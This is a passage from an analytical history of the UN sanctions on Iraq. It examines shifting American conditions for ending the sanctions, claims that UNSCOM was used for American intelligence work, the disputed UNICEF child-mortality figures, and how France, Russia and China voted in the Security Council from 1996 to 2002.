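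The revived contract added little to China's oil supply at first. Iraq planned to burn 60 percent of the field's initial output in a nearby power station, which a Shanghai company had won the contract to build. The Washington Times (2011) reported that production began on 21 June 2011, fourteen years after Rashid had signed the original agreement.

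## The dispute with Washington over what would end the sanctions

France, Russia and China had different interests in Iraq but the same complaint about American policy. They read paragraph 22 of resolution 687 as a bargain in which Iraq would disarm and other countries would then buy its oil again. American officials repeatedly named other conditions, and some implied that nothing would be enough while Saddam Hussein was in power. If they meant it, Iraq could not end the embargo by disarming, because the United States could veto any finding that Iraq had disarmed.

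### Early American conditions

Doubt about what would end the sanctions arose within weeks of the ceasefire resolution. In May 1991 Secretary of State James Baker said the United States did not want to see sanctions relaxed while Saddam was in power, according to *Iraq Sanctions*, a list of American statements by the Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group. The journalist Stanley Meisler's *Impasse in Iraq* (1998) quotes Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, as saying, "All possible sanctions will be maintained until he is gone."

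Shortly before he took office in January 1993, Bill Clinton briefly sounded more flexible, saying that Saddam could have a different relationship with the United States if he changed his behaviour. After heavy criticism, Clinton said his policy was the same as the outgoing administration's. His officials then settled on a different formula, under which Iraq had to comply with every Security Council resolution. In January 1995 Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the UN, specifically mentioned the return of Kuwaiti weapons and other equipment.

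Meisler thought this was much the same policy as Gates's. But Saddam could have returned Kuwaiti equipment and stayed in power, so it was at least possible for him to meet the new conditions.

### Albright's speech of March 1997

Albright made the American condition for ending sanctions much harder to satisfy on 26 March 1997, two months after she became secretary of state. In *Policy Speech on Iraq* (1997), delivered at Georgetown University, she said the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. Iraq had to "prove its peaceful intentions" by complying with all the resolutions. She asked whether Iraq could ever do so under Saddam, and answered that the evidence was "overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions will never be peaceful".

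Albright did not say that Saddam could never earn relief, but this followed from her claims that relief required peaceful intentions and that he would never have them. She added that a change of government in Iraq could change American policy. Even then, Washington would first have wanted to discuss issues beyond the conditions in paragraph 22, namely the new government's independence from Iran, its treatment of minorities, its attitude to terrorism and its military ambitions.

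Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Nizar Hamdoon, replied the next day in a letter to the UN Security Council, *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997). He quoted paragraph 22 and argued that Albright had contradicted it. He was right about the text, but he did not answer her charge that Iraq had lied to the inspectors from the start.

Because ending the sanctions required the Council's agreement, the United States was legally free to vote as it liked. But the Council had to agree on a question of fact, whether Iraq had completed the required disarmament. If the United States had voted no because of Saddam's character, it would have used its vote for a purpose the paragraph does not mention.

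### Clinton's remarks of November 1997

That October the Council debated resolution 1134, which threatened Iraqi leaders with a travel ban for obstructing UNSCOM. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, complained that the sponsors refused to mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's report of significant progress on Iraq's nuclear programme. He thought the Council could consider the nuclear file closed. France's ambassador, Alain Dejammet, also wanted more recognition of progress. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, includes both speeches. Yet Clinton (1997) told Congress in a letter the next month that no Council member had questioned the need to continue the sanctions. At that point members disagreed over how much credit Iraq should get for partial compliance, and what it would still have to do.

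On 29 October Iraq announced that it would no longer accept Americans on the inspection teams, and the UN withdrew its inspectors two weeks later. On 14 November Clinton told reporters that Saddam had just ensured that the sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". Critics often quote the phrase as proof that Washington wanted sanctions to continue until Saddam fell, but Clinton may have been predicting the result of Iraq's defiance rather than announcing a new condition. In the full transcript, *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico* (1997), he went on to rule out any change to the main economic sanctions "as long as he's out of compliance". Two days earlier, in his *Statement on the United Nations Security Council Resolution on Iraq* (1997), he had said that sanctions would remain until Iraq cooperated.

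His spokesman did not clear this up. In the *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1997) that afternoon, McCurry called the conditions for relief "a moot point when it comes to Saddam Hussein". Minutes later, a reporter asked whether the end of Saddam's rule was now a condition for lifting sanctions. McCurry replied that the Security Council had never listed it as one and that the United States was not trying to expand the resolutions "at this moment".

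In December Clinton said Saddam had probably felt that the United States would never vote to lift the sanctions "no matter what he did". The Institute for Public Accuracy ends its quotation there, which makes the remark look like an admission. In the transcript of *The President's News Conference* (1997), Clinton went on to say that Saddam had been "dead wrong on virtually every point". Clinton's statements of late 1997 are weaker evidence of a fixed policy than Albright's speech, which was prepared in advance and left Saddam no way to qualify for relief. But his statements were too inconsistent to show Baghdad, Paris or Moscow what Iraq had to do.

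### The Iraq Liberation Act

Congress made its own position explicit in the *Iraq Liberation Act of 1998*, which the House passed on 5 October 1998 and the Senate passed two days later by unanimous consent. Section 3 says that American policy should be to "support efforts to remove the regime headed by Saddam Hussein from power". The Act allowed the president to give Iraqi opposition groups up to $97 million of military equipment, services and training, as well as $2 million for broadcasting. It did not authorise him to use American forces against Iraq.

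Clinton signed the act on 31 October. His *Statement on Signing the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998* described support for the opposition as the "sense of the Congress" and the new powers as discretionary. He said he would keep working through the Security Council's resolutions, but also that the changes he wanted would not happen under Iraq's current leaders. The Cato Institute, which opposed the law, later described his administration as unenthusiastic about carrying it out.

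The Act made American consent to sanctions relief less likely, although it changed neither the sanctions nor resolution 687. A president who agreed to lift the oil embargo would have restored the income of a government that Congress had voted to help overthrow.

Section 7 also called on the United States to bring Iraq's creditors together after Saddam's fall to agree on a common response to his debts. Russia had reason to dislike the idea because it could hope for better terms by dealing with Iraq separately.

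Iraq had suspended cooperation with UNSCOM in August, before the House took up the Iraq Liberation Act, so the Act cannot have caused the breakdown of inspections. Even after Clinton signed it, American officials did not consistently describe removing Saddam as a condition for sanctions relief. On 10 November State Department spokesman James Rubin said that sanctions would stay until Iraq had complied with the resolutions, including those on Kuwaiti prisoners and equipment. Later he said that Saddam only had to do what he had agreed to do, "cooperating with UNSCOM".

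### Why the conditions mattered

Meisler argued that the threat of an American veto had "wiped out any incentive" for Saddam to cooperate. Suppose that relief is worth B to Iraq and that complying costs it C, which includes the loss of its remaining weapons knowledge and the humiliation of letting inspectors into its security offices. Let p be the chance of relief if Iraq complies and q the chance of relief if it does not. Iraq gains from complying only if:

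(p − q) × B > C

With B at 100 and C at 20, these hypothetical chances give different results:

| What Iraq expects | p | q | Benefit of complying, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance will probably bring relief | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Washington will probably refuse relief | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Sanctions may well collapse anyway | 0.5 | 0.35 | 15 |

The benefit of complying exceeds the cost of 20 only in the first case. As France, Russia and China complained, American statements about Saddam's future lowered p, the chance that Iraq would get relief if it complied. As Washington complained, the three countries' campaign for relief and their companies' eagerness to do business raised q, the chance that Iraq would get relief without complying. Both complaints could be true, and together the two effects would have left Iraq with almost no reason to comply in the hope of relief.

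This calculation leaves out the threat of force, which could make Iraq comply even if it expected no relief. In November 1998, when American and British forces were ready to attack, Iraq withdrew its decisions to stop cooperating, as Clinton described in *Remarks on the Situation in Iraq and an Exchange With Reporters* (1998). But the threat did not secure lasting cooperation, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq the following month.

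The conditions for relief also mattered to the countries enforcing the sanctions. A government that stops its companies from trading with Iraq bears a cost every year, which it can justify more easily if it expects the sanctions to disarm Iraq and then end. If only a change of government in Iraq can end them, the cost has no obvious limit.

Washington also defended the sanctions on the grounds that they kept Iraq too poor to rebuild its army. Albright said that sanctions, inspections and monitoring had trapped Iraq in a "strategic box". This position had some logic, because sanctions can contain a country whether or not it wants to comply. But it depended on Iraq's trading partners continuing to enforce the embargo, and France, Russia and China had voted in 1991 for a resolution that offered Iraq a way to end the sanctions.

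### American intelligence and UNSCOM

France, Russia and China also needed to trust the inspectors, because their reports would determine whether Iraq had met paragraph 22. In 1998, some critics had already accused the United States of interfering in UNSCOM's work. A more serious allegation followed on 6 January 1999, three weeks after the air strikes, when Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi government as part of an effort to undermine it.

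His sources were unnamed confidants of Annan. Annan's spokesman rejected their account of Annan's views the same day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that his staff were spies or had helped spies. American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a byproduct of the search for weapons, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999).

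Two days later the Post published a fuller account, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (1999). For nearly three years the United States had intermittently listened to the coded radio messages of Saddam's closest security forces, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. In 1996 and 1997 the inspectors carried ordinary commercial receivers, and the recordings were delivered by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

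UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to want these messages, since they could reveal where Iraq was hiding weapons, but they could also reveal how Saddam protected himself. According to Arms Control Today, the first reports claimed that this information had helped Washington choose targets for the December air strikes.

In March Gellman (1999) described a separate operation, unknown to UNSCOM, in which American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in its teams for three years to spy on the Iraqi military. Technicians hid antennas in the inspectors' equipment to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, and the information had nothing to do with banned weapons. Gellman cited government employees and documents, so his account was more than a rumour, but American officials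 refused to comment directly. Washington had confirmed the earlier eavesdropping but not this operation.

Arms Control Today wrote that the January and February reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The reports did not show that UNSCOM's findings about Iraqi weapons were wrong, since inspectors who passed recordings to Washington could still have assessed the weapons accurately. But they made Iraq's refusal to admit American inspectors look more reasonable than it had in 1997 and gave Russia and China a strong argument against sending UNSCOM back. They came too late to have caused the split in the Council or the inspectors' departure.

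### Iraq's concealment

Britain and the United States replied that Iraq was to blame for the length of the sanctions because it had hidden much of its past weapons work until Hussein Kamel defected in 1995. In her Georgetown speech, Albright said that Kamel had directed much of the deception and that his defection led to major revelations about biological weapons. But Iraq, she said, soon went back to obstructing the inspectors. She also cited Rolf Ekeus, then UNSCOM's chairman, who thought it highly likely that Iraq still had working Scud missiles, probably with chemical or biological warheads.

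Iraq's early deception is hard to blame on American statements. Its first weapons declaration was due in April 1991, so it had probably begun hiding some weapons before Baker spoke in May.

Clinton also suggested that divisions in the Council had encouraged Iraq to resist. In his December 1997 news conference, he said Saddam had thought he could split the alliance because other countries wanted to do business with him, he owed some of them money that he could not repay under sanctions, and they were tired of enforcing the embargo.

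The Iraq Survey Group's postwar findings, in *Regime Strategic Intent*, and the chapters published with it, support parts of both cases:

- **Weapons:** Iraq had essentially destroyed its banned weapons capability in 1991, and the investigators found no evidence that it had kept any Scud-type missiles after that year. Ekeus and Albright were wrong about the missiles. But Iraq said it had destroyed the missiles on its own, and UNSCOM could not verify this, so France, Russia and China had no good way of knowing that Iraq was telling the truth.
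- **Intentions:** Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes after the sanctions ended, which supports Albright's distrust of him. The investigators found no written plan and relied largely on what his lieutenants understood him to want.
- **Division:** Saddam ordered his diplomats to influence France, Russia and China, and wanted at least to divide the five permanent members. Clinton had described this strategy fairly accurately.
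- **Incentives:** At first Saddam expected the sanctions to be short. By 1998 he believed that he had met the Council's demands and would get nothing for it, so he resigned himself to the sanctions and worked to make them ineffective. This supports the argument that the lack of relief discouraged cooperation.

Saddam was wrong to believe he had complied, because destroying weapons in secret and without records did not satisfy resolution 687. If he had produced a full account in 1991, the United States would have had to choose between honouring paragraph 22 of the resolution and openly vetoing sanctions relief. UNSCOM never certified that Iraq had disarmed, so Washington never had to make that choice. In December 1998 Meisler thought the Clinton administration would have found it difficult to refuse relief if the inspectors had declared Iraq in compliance, whatever its officials had said before.

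## The humanitarian case against the sanctions

A government could oppose the sanctions because of the harm they did to civilians, even if it believed that Iraq was still hiding weapons. By the late 1990s many people believed that the sanctions had killed half a million Iraqi children, a figure best known from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. Later surveys suggest that this figure was far too high, but other evidence of hardship has proved much more reliable.

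### Early reports of suffering

In March 1991 the UN official Martti Ahtisaari toured Iraq with five teams of specialists and reported that the war had had "near-apocalyptic results" on its economy. He warned that food and medicine would not be enough, because without energy Iraq could not purify water, pump sewage or keep food from spoiling. A second UN mission, under the Aga Khan, went that July and estimated that four months of greatly reduced public services would cost $2.6 billion. The oil sales that the Security Council offered that year, which Iraq refused, would have raised much less, leaving at most $1.12 billion for six months of relief and other costs after compensation for the invasion of Kuwait. In *UN agency reports on the humanitarian situation in Iraq*, a guide for the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, a Cambridge University group, Rowat writes that the Council had overridden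 the Secretary-General's advice to allow more.

Estimates of child deaths came from surveys of mothers. In late 1991 the International Study Team, a group of researchers, asked women across Iraq about births since 1985. From their answers, the team estimated that deaths before the age of five rose from 43 per 1,000 children in the years before 1991 to 128 per 1,000 in the first eight months of that year. Those months included the bombing, two uprisings and mass flight, so the survey could not isolate the effect of sanctions.

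In 1995 a mission from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization interviewed 768 mothers in Baghdad, using field staff supplied by the Iraqi government. Two of its members extended the results to the whole country and wrote in The Lancet, a medical journal, that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. In 1997 one of them published a more cautious letter. Interviewers had gone back to the women who reported deaths, this time with Jordanian colleagues and international supervisors, and the women did not confirm many of the deaths. Some of the reported deaths had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

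The correction attracted little attention, and the original number was already famous. In May 1996 the television interviewer Lesley Stahl told Madeleine Albright that half a million children had reportedly died and asked whether the price was worth it. Albright called it a very hard choice but answered, "we think the price is worth it." Because she did not dispute the number, she appeared to accept it on behalf of the United States.

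### The child mortality surveys of 1999

UNICEF organised two much larger surveys in 1999. It worked with local authorities in the Kurdish north and with Saddam Hussein's government in the centre and south, where about 85 percent of the population lived. UNICEF's preliminary report describes how the second of these chose its households:

1. It covered all 79 districts under Baghdad's control and picked two sub-districts in each, giving those with more people a greater chance of selection.
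2. It divided each sub-district into urban and rural parts and picked clusters of households from both, again favouring the larger ones.
3. It picked 15 households at random in each cluster from the address lists of Iraq's 1997 census.

The interviewers were 154 women who had recently graduated from medical school. They visited 23,920 households and interviewed 23,105 women who were or had been married, asking each for the date of every birth, whether the child was alive and, if not, the age at death. The women reported 99,917 births.

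The results showed opposite trends in the two parts of the country during the 1990s:

| Period | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births, centre and south | Same rate, Kurdish north |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1989 | 56 | 80 |
| 1989 to 1994 | 92 | 90 |
| 1994 to 1999 | 131 | 72 |

To guard against tampering, UNICEF required interviewers to write in ballpoint pen and initial any change, had an international consultant watch the data entry, and received a copy of the computer file every evening. But the Iraqi government supplied the interviewers and their supervisors, and the use of pen could reveal changes to a completed form but not deaths that an interviewer had invented. UNICEF replied that invented deaths would have distorted the spread of births and deaths over time, and that a panel of experts had looked for such distortions and found none.

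### How UNICEF reached half a million

UNICEF's *Iraq surveys show 'humanitarian emergency'* (1999), a press release of 12 August, announced the results. The agency's director, Carol Bellamy, said that if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s, half a million fewer children under five would have died between 1991 and 1998. The calculation for each year has this form:

excess deaths = births × (actual death rate − expected death rate)

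If, in round numbers, Iraq had 800,000 births a year and averaged 118 deaths per 1,000 births instead of the expected 40, the difference of 78 per 1,000 would amount to 62,400 excess deaths a year, or about 500,000 in eight years.

Rowat, drawing on conversations with the epidemiologist Richard Garfield, identified three assumptions behind UNICEF's figure. UNICEF had assumed that mortality would have continued to fall in a straight line, that Iraqi women were having as many children as before, and that the national rate in 1990 was 50 per 1,000. The second assumption probably made the estimate too high, because women were marrying later and having fewer children. The third may have made it too low, because other estimates put the 1990 rate well below 50.

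The formula compares Iraq with an imagined Iraq that had neither the 1991 war nor the sanctions, so it cannot separate deaths caused by the war from deaths caused by the sanctions. UNICEF (1999) acknowledged this in a briefing dated four days after the press release. It said the surveys were "never intended" to count the children who had died as a result of sanctions, and that any such figure would be questionable. UNICEF apparently meant the briefing mainly for internal use, which may be one reason the warning had so little effect.

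American and British officials disputed the estimate of half a million child deaths but accepted the results from the north. The contrast with the rest of Iraq suited them because the UN ran the relief programme in the north, which suggested that Saddam's government was to blame for the deaths elsewhere. Lederer (1999) reported the same contrast for the Associated Press in *UNICEF Releases Child Deaths Survey*. But UNICEF rejected that inference in its briefing. The Oil-for-Food Programme had been running for only two and a half years, too short to explain a difference measured over five years. The north had also received more foreign aid per person since 1991, and goods crossed its borders more easily.

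### The surveys that found no such rise

After the invasion of 2003, researchers could question Iraqi mothers without the involvement of Saddam's officials. The UN Development Programme paid for a survey of 21,000 households in 2004. Its organisers thought the women were leaving out child deaths and sent interviewers back to every household, but the death rate was still surprisingly low. UNICEF and the new Iraqi government surveyed 18,000 households in 2006 and about 36,000 in 2011. All three surveys put under-five mortality in the second half of the 1990s at around 40 per 1,000. They show a slight rise between 1990 and 1991, but no sign of the huge rise reported earlier.

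*Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) concluded that Saddam's government had rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted, possibly during the interviews or data entry. In 2005 a working group of the Independent Inquiry Committee had suggested tampering, based on the 1997 census, but Tim Dyson, a population researcher at the London School of Economics, was among those who rejected the idea. He changed his mind when better surveys appeared, as he explained in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (Dyson, 2009).

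The evidence that the 1999 figures were wrong is very strong. The two surveys of that year together imply a national rate of about 120 deaths per 1,000. Mothers do forget or conceal deaths, and older women do so more often, but for that rate to be right, women would have had to leave out two-thirds of the deaths in three separate surveys. The evidence for deliberate fraud is more indirect. Dyson and Cetorelli cite no order from Baghdad and no confession, and they could not say who changed what. But anyone who attributes the figures to honest error has to explain why the large discrepancy appeared in the part of the country where Saddam's government supplied the staff.

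GICJ, an advocacy group, attacks their conclusion as an attempt to excuse the sanctions in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. Earlier, in *Annual mortality rates and excess deaths of children under five in Iraq*, Blacker, Jones and Ali (2003) had used the 1999 surveys to estimate that under-five mortality jumped from about 63 per 1,000 in the late 1980s to 118 in 1991. They were 95 percent certain that there were between 380,000 and 480,000 excess deaths, a range that accounts for sampling error but not for false answers. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* compares their estimate with one by Mason and colleagues, who put the excess at no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996.

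A flat death rate can hide excess deaths if the rate would otherwise have fallen. If the true rate was 40 per 1,000 births and would have averaged 30 without the war and the sanctions, then with 800,000 births a year there were 64,000 excess deaths over eight years, about an eighth of UNICEF's figure. Nobody knows what the rate would have been, but Dyson and Cetorelli find that Iraq had made much slower progress than Syria or Jordan since the early 1980s, before there were any sanctions.

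The UN quietly lowered its estimates of Iraqi child mortality in 2009. Politicians kept citing the old figures, and not only those who opposed the sanctions. In 2010 Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister during the invasion, told the Iraq Inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 to 40, and credited the removal of Saddam.

### The damage that is not in doubt

Dyson and Cetorelli accept that living conditions in the 1990s were extremely harsh and that sanctions greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine. Much of the detail comes from the United Nations' *Report of the second panel* (1999), which a panel of UN officials wrote for the Security Council:

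| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $3,416 (1984) | Under $1,036 (1998) |
| Food energy per person per day | 3,120 kilocalories (about 1990) | About 1,300 before the Oil-for-Food Programme, 2,030 by early 1999 |
| Malnutrition among children under five | 12% (1991) | 23% (1996) |
| Electricity | 8,903 megawatts of capacity (1990) | About 3,500 megawatts generated (1999) |

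Access to drinking water had fallen to half its 1990 level in the towns and to a third in the countryside. The panel also reported power cuts of up to six hours a day. By 1995 UN agencies in Iraq were describing "pre-famine conditions", according to Human Rights Watch's *Explanatory Memorandum Regarding the Comprehensive Embargo on Iraq* (2000).

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Foreign engineers could see the condition of power stations themselves, and hundreds of foreign aid workers were in the country. Iraqi agencies took part in several of the malnutrition surveys, so those figures may also be exaggerated. The panel also cited a tripling of child mortality by 1997, which the later surveys contradict. Malnutrition could have been widespread while the death rate stayed fairly stable if the government's food ration kept hungry children alive, and Dyson and Cetorelli think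 the ration probably helped.

Sanctions were one of several causes of Iraq's hardship. The bombing of 1991 wrecked power and water systems, and the sanctions then made it hard to pay for repairs or import spare parts. Iraq's government turned down the first offers of oil sales and later ran relief badly. In February 1999 the Secretary-General reported that the government had distributed less than half of the medical supplies delivered under the Programme, partly because of poor management and a shortage of transport. Dyson and Cetorelli go further and call the sanctions "a very small part" of the disasters Saddam brought on Iraq. Their mortality figures do not establish this, since an embargo can ruin incomes and public services without causing a large rise in child deaths.

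### The Council's panel and the UN coordinators

The Security Council set up the panel on 30 January 1999, six weeks after the American and British air strikes exposed the Council's divisions. Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, chaired it. The members did not visit Iraq, partly for lack of time, but three of them had already spent long periods there. The panel judged the data "generally reliable".

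Their report criticised Iraq's government as well as the sanctions, but concluded that Iraqis would not be suffering such deprivation without the Council's prolonged measures and the effects of war. Even a perfectly run Oil-for-Food Programme could not meet their needs, because Iraq needed an economic recovery.

According to Rowat, the panel suggested removing the limit on oil sales, speeding up deliveries of spare parts for the oil industry, temporarily reducing the share of revenue that went to compensation, and allowing foreign investment in Iraqi oil. Resolution 1284 adopted many of the panel's recommendations that December, but not those on compensation and foreign investment. Allowing foreign investment would have raised money for civilians and removed the main obstacle to Lukoil's work at West Qurna. A French or Russian diplomat could therefore support the proposal for humanitarian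 reasons, commercial reasons or both, and the vote would not show which.

Denis Halliday, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Iraq, resigned over the sanctions in 1998, and his successor, Hans von Sponeck, did the same in February 2000. Von Sponeck complained that UN headquarters and the 661 Committee had blocked all his attempts to assess the overall condition of the Iraqi people. He was allowed to assess only the Oil-for-Food Programme.

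Neither man represented a government with contracts in Iraq, so commercial interest does not explain their protests. Their resignations are good evidence that people who knew the relief work well thought it inadequate. They add little to the evidence on child deaths, which nobody could count from Baghdad without a reliable survey.

### Iraq's publicity

Iraq had been publishing its own death tolls. In January 1999 its health minister announced that war, the embargo and military strikes had killed an additional 428,920 children under five and 1,873,464 people of all ages. Rowat noticed that the figure for children was close to UNICEF's, and pointed out that Iraq could not have copied it, since UNICEF had not yet collected its data. He did not consider that Iraqi officials might have shaped UNICEF's data to fit the government's existing claims. If Dyson and Cetorelli are right about the fraud,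 the agreement between the two figures is not evidence that either is correct.

UNICEF's findings were far more persuasive than similar figures from Iraq's health ministry, which were easy to dismiss as propaganda. UNICEF had designed the questionnaire, hired outside experts and defended the results in public. Iraq rewarded some foreign campaigners with oil allocations, but many opposed the sanctions without being paid. In January 2000 Human Rights Watch urged the Security Council to restructure the embargo and also to put Iraq's leaders on trial for war crimes.

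### What the three governments made of the evidence

France used the humanitarian argument most directly. In August 2000 its foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, called the sanctions cruel, ineffective and dangerous. This position was also popular in France.

China condemned the "unfair blockade" in 1994, which could have meant that it harmed Iraq's people or that it infringed Iraq's rights as a state. The main Chinese and Russian complaints in the Security Council were about air strikes, no-fly zones and recognition of Iraq's disarmament, and did not depend on whether Iraqi civilians had enough to eat.

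The three governments had good reason to believe that the harm was severe. UN missions had reported it since 1991, the Council's own panel had confirmed it, and independent experts had approved UNICEF's survey. They had less reason to treat half a million deaths as an established fact, because The Lancet had published the correction to the 1995 survey, and *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 to 1998* (1999), Garfield's review of 22 field studies, reported no agreement on how far mortality had risen or who was responsible. The surveys that discredited the figure all came after 2003, so they are not evidence that anyone was insincere in 1999.

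It is harder to establish whether this belief moved them. Ahtisaari delivered his report in March 1991, and France, the Soviet Union and China voted for resolution 687 within weeks. France, Russia and China broke openly with Washington in 1994, and the first estimate of half a million deaths appeared in 1995. Knowledge of the suffering was not enough to turn them against the sanctions in 1991, and the death tolls came too late to have caused the break. By 1999 all three could cite those death tolls to oppose the embargo without defending Saddam's record on weapons.

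## How the three voted in the Security Council, 1996 to 2002

France, Russia and China never vetoed a resolution on Iraq between 1996 and 2002. They supported some of the demands and penalties that Britain and the United States proposed, and abstained on others. France once refused to take part in a vote. The resolutions still passed, but Iraq could judge from these votes how far the Council was likely to go if it disobeyed.

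### What an abstention does

A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, so seven abstentions defeat it even if nobody votes against it. When France, Russia and China all abstained, they needed four of the ten elected members to join them to block a resolution. In October 1997 only two did, and the resolution passed with ten votes, one more than it needed.

Vetoing a new resolution would have gained France, Russia and China little, because the embargo had no end date and would have continued anyway. In October 1997 a veto would have stopped only a threatened travel ban. In early December 1999 it would have let the Oil-for-Food Programme expire. Two weeks later it would have left Iraq under the embargo with no new inspectorate and no procedure for suspending sanctions. A veto would also have antagonised the United States, whose consent the three needed to end the embargo.

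A resolution that passed with ten votes bound Iraq as much as one that passed with fifteen, but abstentions could affect whether Iraq expected to be penalized for disobeying. If the Council threatened a penalty, it usually had to vote again to impose it, and three countries that could block that vote had just declined to support the threat. Suppose Iraq gains 20 from obstructing the inspectors and would lose 50 from the penalty. If it thinks the chance of the penalty is 80 percent, it expects to lose 40, which is more than it gains, so it should cooperate. If the abstentions lower that chance to 20 percent, it expects to lose only 10 and should obstruct.

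The three moved back and forth between support and abstention:

| Resolution | Subject | For, against, abstaining | France, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1115, 21 June 1997 | Demands access for UNSCOM | 15, 0, 0 | All in favour |
| 1134, 23 October 1997 | Threatens a travel ban | 10, 0, 5 | All abstained |
| 1137, 12 November 1997 | Imposes the travel ban | 15, 0, 0 | All in favour |
| 1275, 19 November 1999 | Extends Oil-for-Food by two weeks | 15, 0, 0 | All in favour |
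| 1280, 3 December 1999 | Extends it by one week | 11, 0, 3 | Russia and China abstained, France did not vote |
| 1281, 10 December 1999 | Extends it by 180 days | 15, 0, 0 | All in favour |
| 1284, 17 December 1999 | Creates UNMOVIC and offers to suspend sanctions | 11, 0, 4 | All abstained |
| 1302, 8 June 2000 | Extends Oil-for-Food by 180 days | 15, 0, 0 | All in favour |

### The travel ban of 1997

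In June 1997 Iraq kept UNSCOM out of several sites, and its officials said they were acting on the highest authority. Britain, the United States and seven elected members responded with a draft resolution that would have imposed new sanctions. They then took the new sanctions out of the draft, and *Security Council resolution 1115 (1997)* records that all fifteen members voted for the revised text.

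Resolution 1115 suspended the regular reviews of the sanctions until October. The American representative, Edward Gnehm, said that neither of the two reviews affected could have led to any relief, so the suspension made no practical difference to Iraq. The Council also expressed its "firm intention" to penalise the officials responsible unless UNSCOM reported "substantial compliance" in October. China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, voted for the resolution but called threats of further sanctions unfair. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, welcomed the softened version as more balanced, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Iraq Give Inspectors of UN Special Commission Immediate and Unconditional Access* (1997).

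In October, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, could not report substantial compliance. Iraq had denied his inspectors access to sites three more times, and on 13 September an Iraqi officer aboard a helicopter had manhandled an UNSCOM investigator who was trying to photograph vehicles from it. Butler also reported that most inspections had gone ahead without trouble, and that his staff had made progress on missiles and chemical weapons but almost none on biological weapons. The United Nations' *Security Council Expresses Firm Intention to Take Measures by April 1998* (1997) summarises his findings.

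Under the terms that all fifteen members had accepted in June, the Council now had grounds to impose penalties. Resolution 1134 instead proposed a ban on foreign travel by the officials responsible, which the Council would impose only if the obstruction continued, with April 1998 as the final test. France, Russia and China abstained even on this weaker measure, along with Egypt and Kenya.

According to the record of the UN Security Council's *3826th Meeting* (1997), Lavrov objected not only to the sponsors' refusal to mention progress on the nuclear file but also to their replacing "substantial compliance" with new wording, which he said would confuse the standard Iraq had to meet. He also objected to a clause, added the day before, under which the Council would start listing the officials to punish before it had decided whether to punish them. He admitted that Iraq had not accounted for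 all its weapons, but thought that "isolated incidents" did not justify immediate sanctions.

France's ambassador, Alain Dejammet, pointed out that Butler had not asked for immediate sanctions, and feared the wording would suggest that the Council had already begun to impose them. He also wanted the Council to encourage Butler in his work with the Iraqis and, above all, to stay united. France's abstention seemed at odds with that last aim, but Dejammet blamed the sponsors for refusing to spend a little longer on the text. Egypt and Russia had also wanted to keep working on it, and China regretted that the sponsors had not accepted amendments that several delegations had proposed.

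Other members argued that Iraq was substantially complying because it had blocked only six of 670 inspections. The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, replied that by that logic a man who walked into a bank 670 times and robbed it six times would be a "substantially law-abiding" citizen. The proportion is a poor measure of cooperation because Iraq chose which inspections to block. If it had anything to hide, it would have blocked inspectors only at the sites where it was hidden.

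Six days after the vote, Iraq announced it would no longer accept Americans on the inspection teams. Tariq Aziz's letter to the Council cited resolution 1134 as an example of American "pressure and blackmail", according to the Iraq Inquiry. The five abstentions may have encouraged him, since the ban applied only to Americans and the Council had just divided over American policy. But they were probably not the only cause, because Richardson said Iraq's ambassador had already threatened to end cooperation if the Council imposed new sanctions. Baghdad was therefore considering a break before it knew how the three would vote.

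France, Russia and China had been willing to overlook patchy cooperation, but they would not accept Iraq's claim that it could choose its own inspectors. On 30 October Iraq turned back three American members of an inspection party at an airfield, and over the following week it repeatedly refused to let Americans into the sites that UNSCOM wanted to see. On 12 November all fifteen Council members, including the three, voted for resolution 1137, which imposed the travel ban five months before the April test. Egypt's ambassador, who had abstained in October, said that Iraq had left him no option.

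Unlike the embargo, the ban would end without another Council vote, one day after UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was giving inspectors full access (United Nations, 1997). The United States therefore could not have used its veto to prolong it. This may have made the ban easier for the three to accept, since they objected to the embargo largely because Iraq could not see how it would end.

Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, mediated between Iraq and the Council that month. By January 1998 UNSCOM was inspecting again.

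### Annan's agreement and the bombing of 1998

The crisis over Iraq's eight "presidential sites" began on 19 January 1998, when Iraq refused to discuss with Butler how his teams would inspect them. All members of the Council considered this unacceptable, according to *France and the crisis of the presidential sites in Iraq*, but they disagreed over whether it justified an attack. A French envoy and a Russian envoy went to Baghdad and exchanged information there. Iraq then agreed in principle to open the sites, but the practical arrangements were still not agreed.

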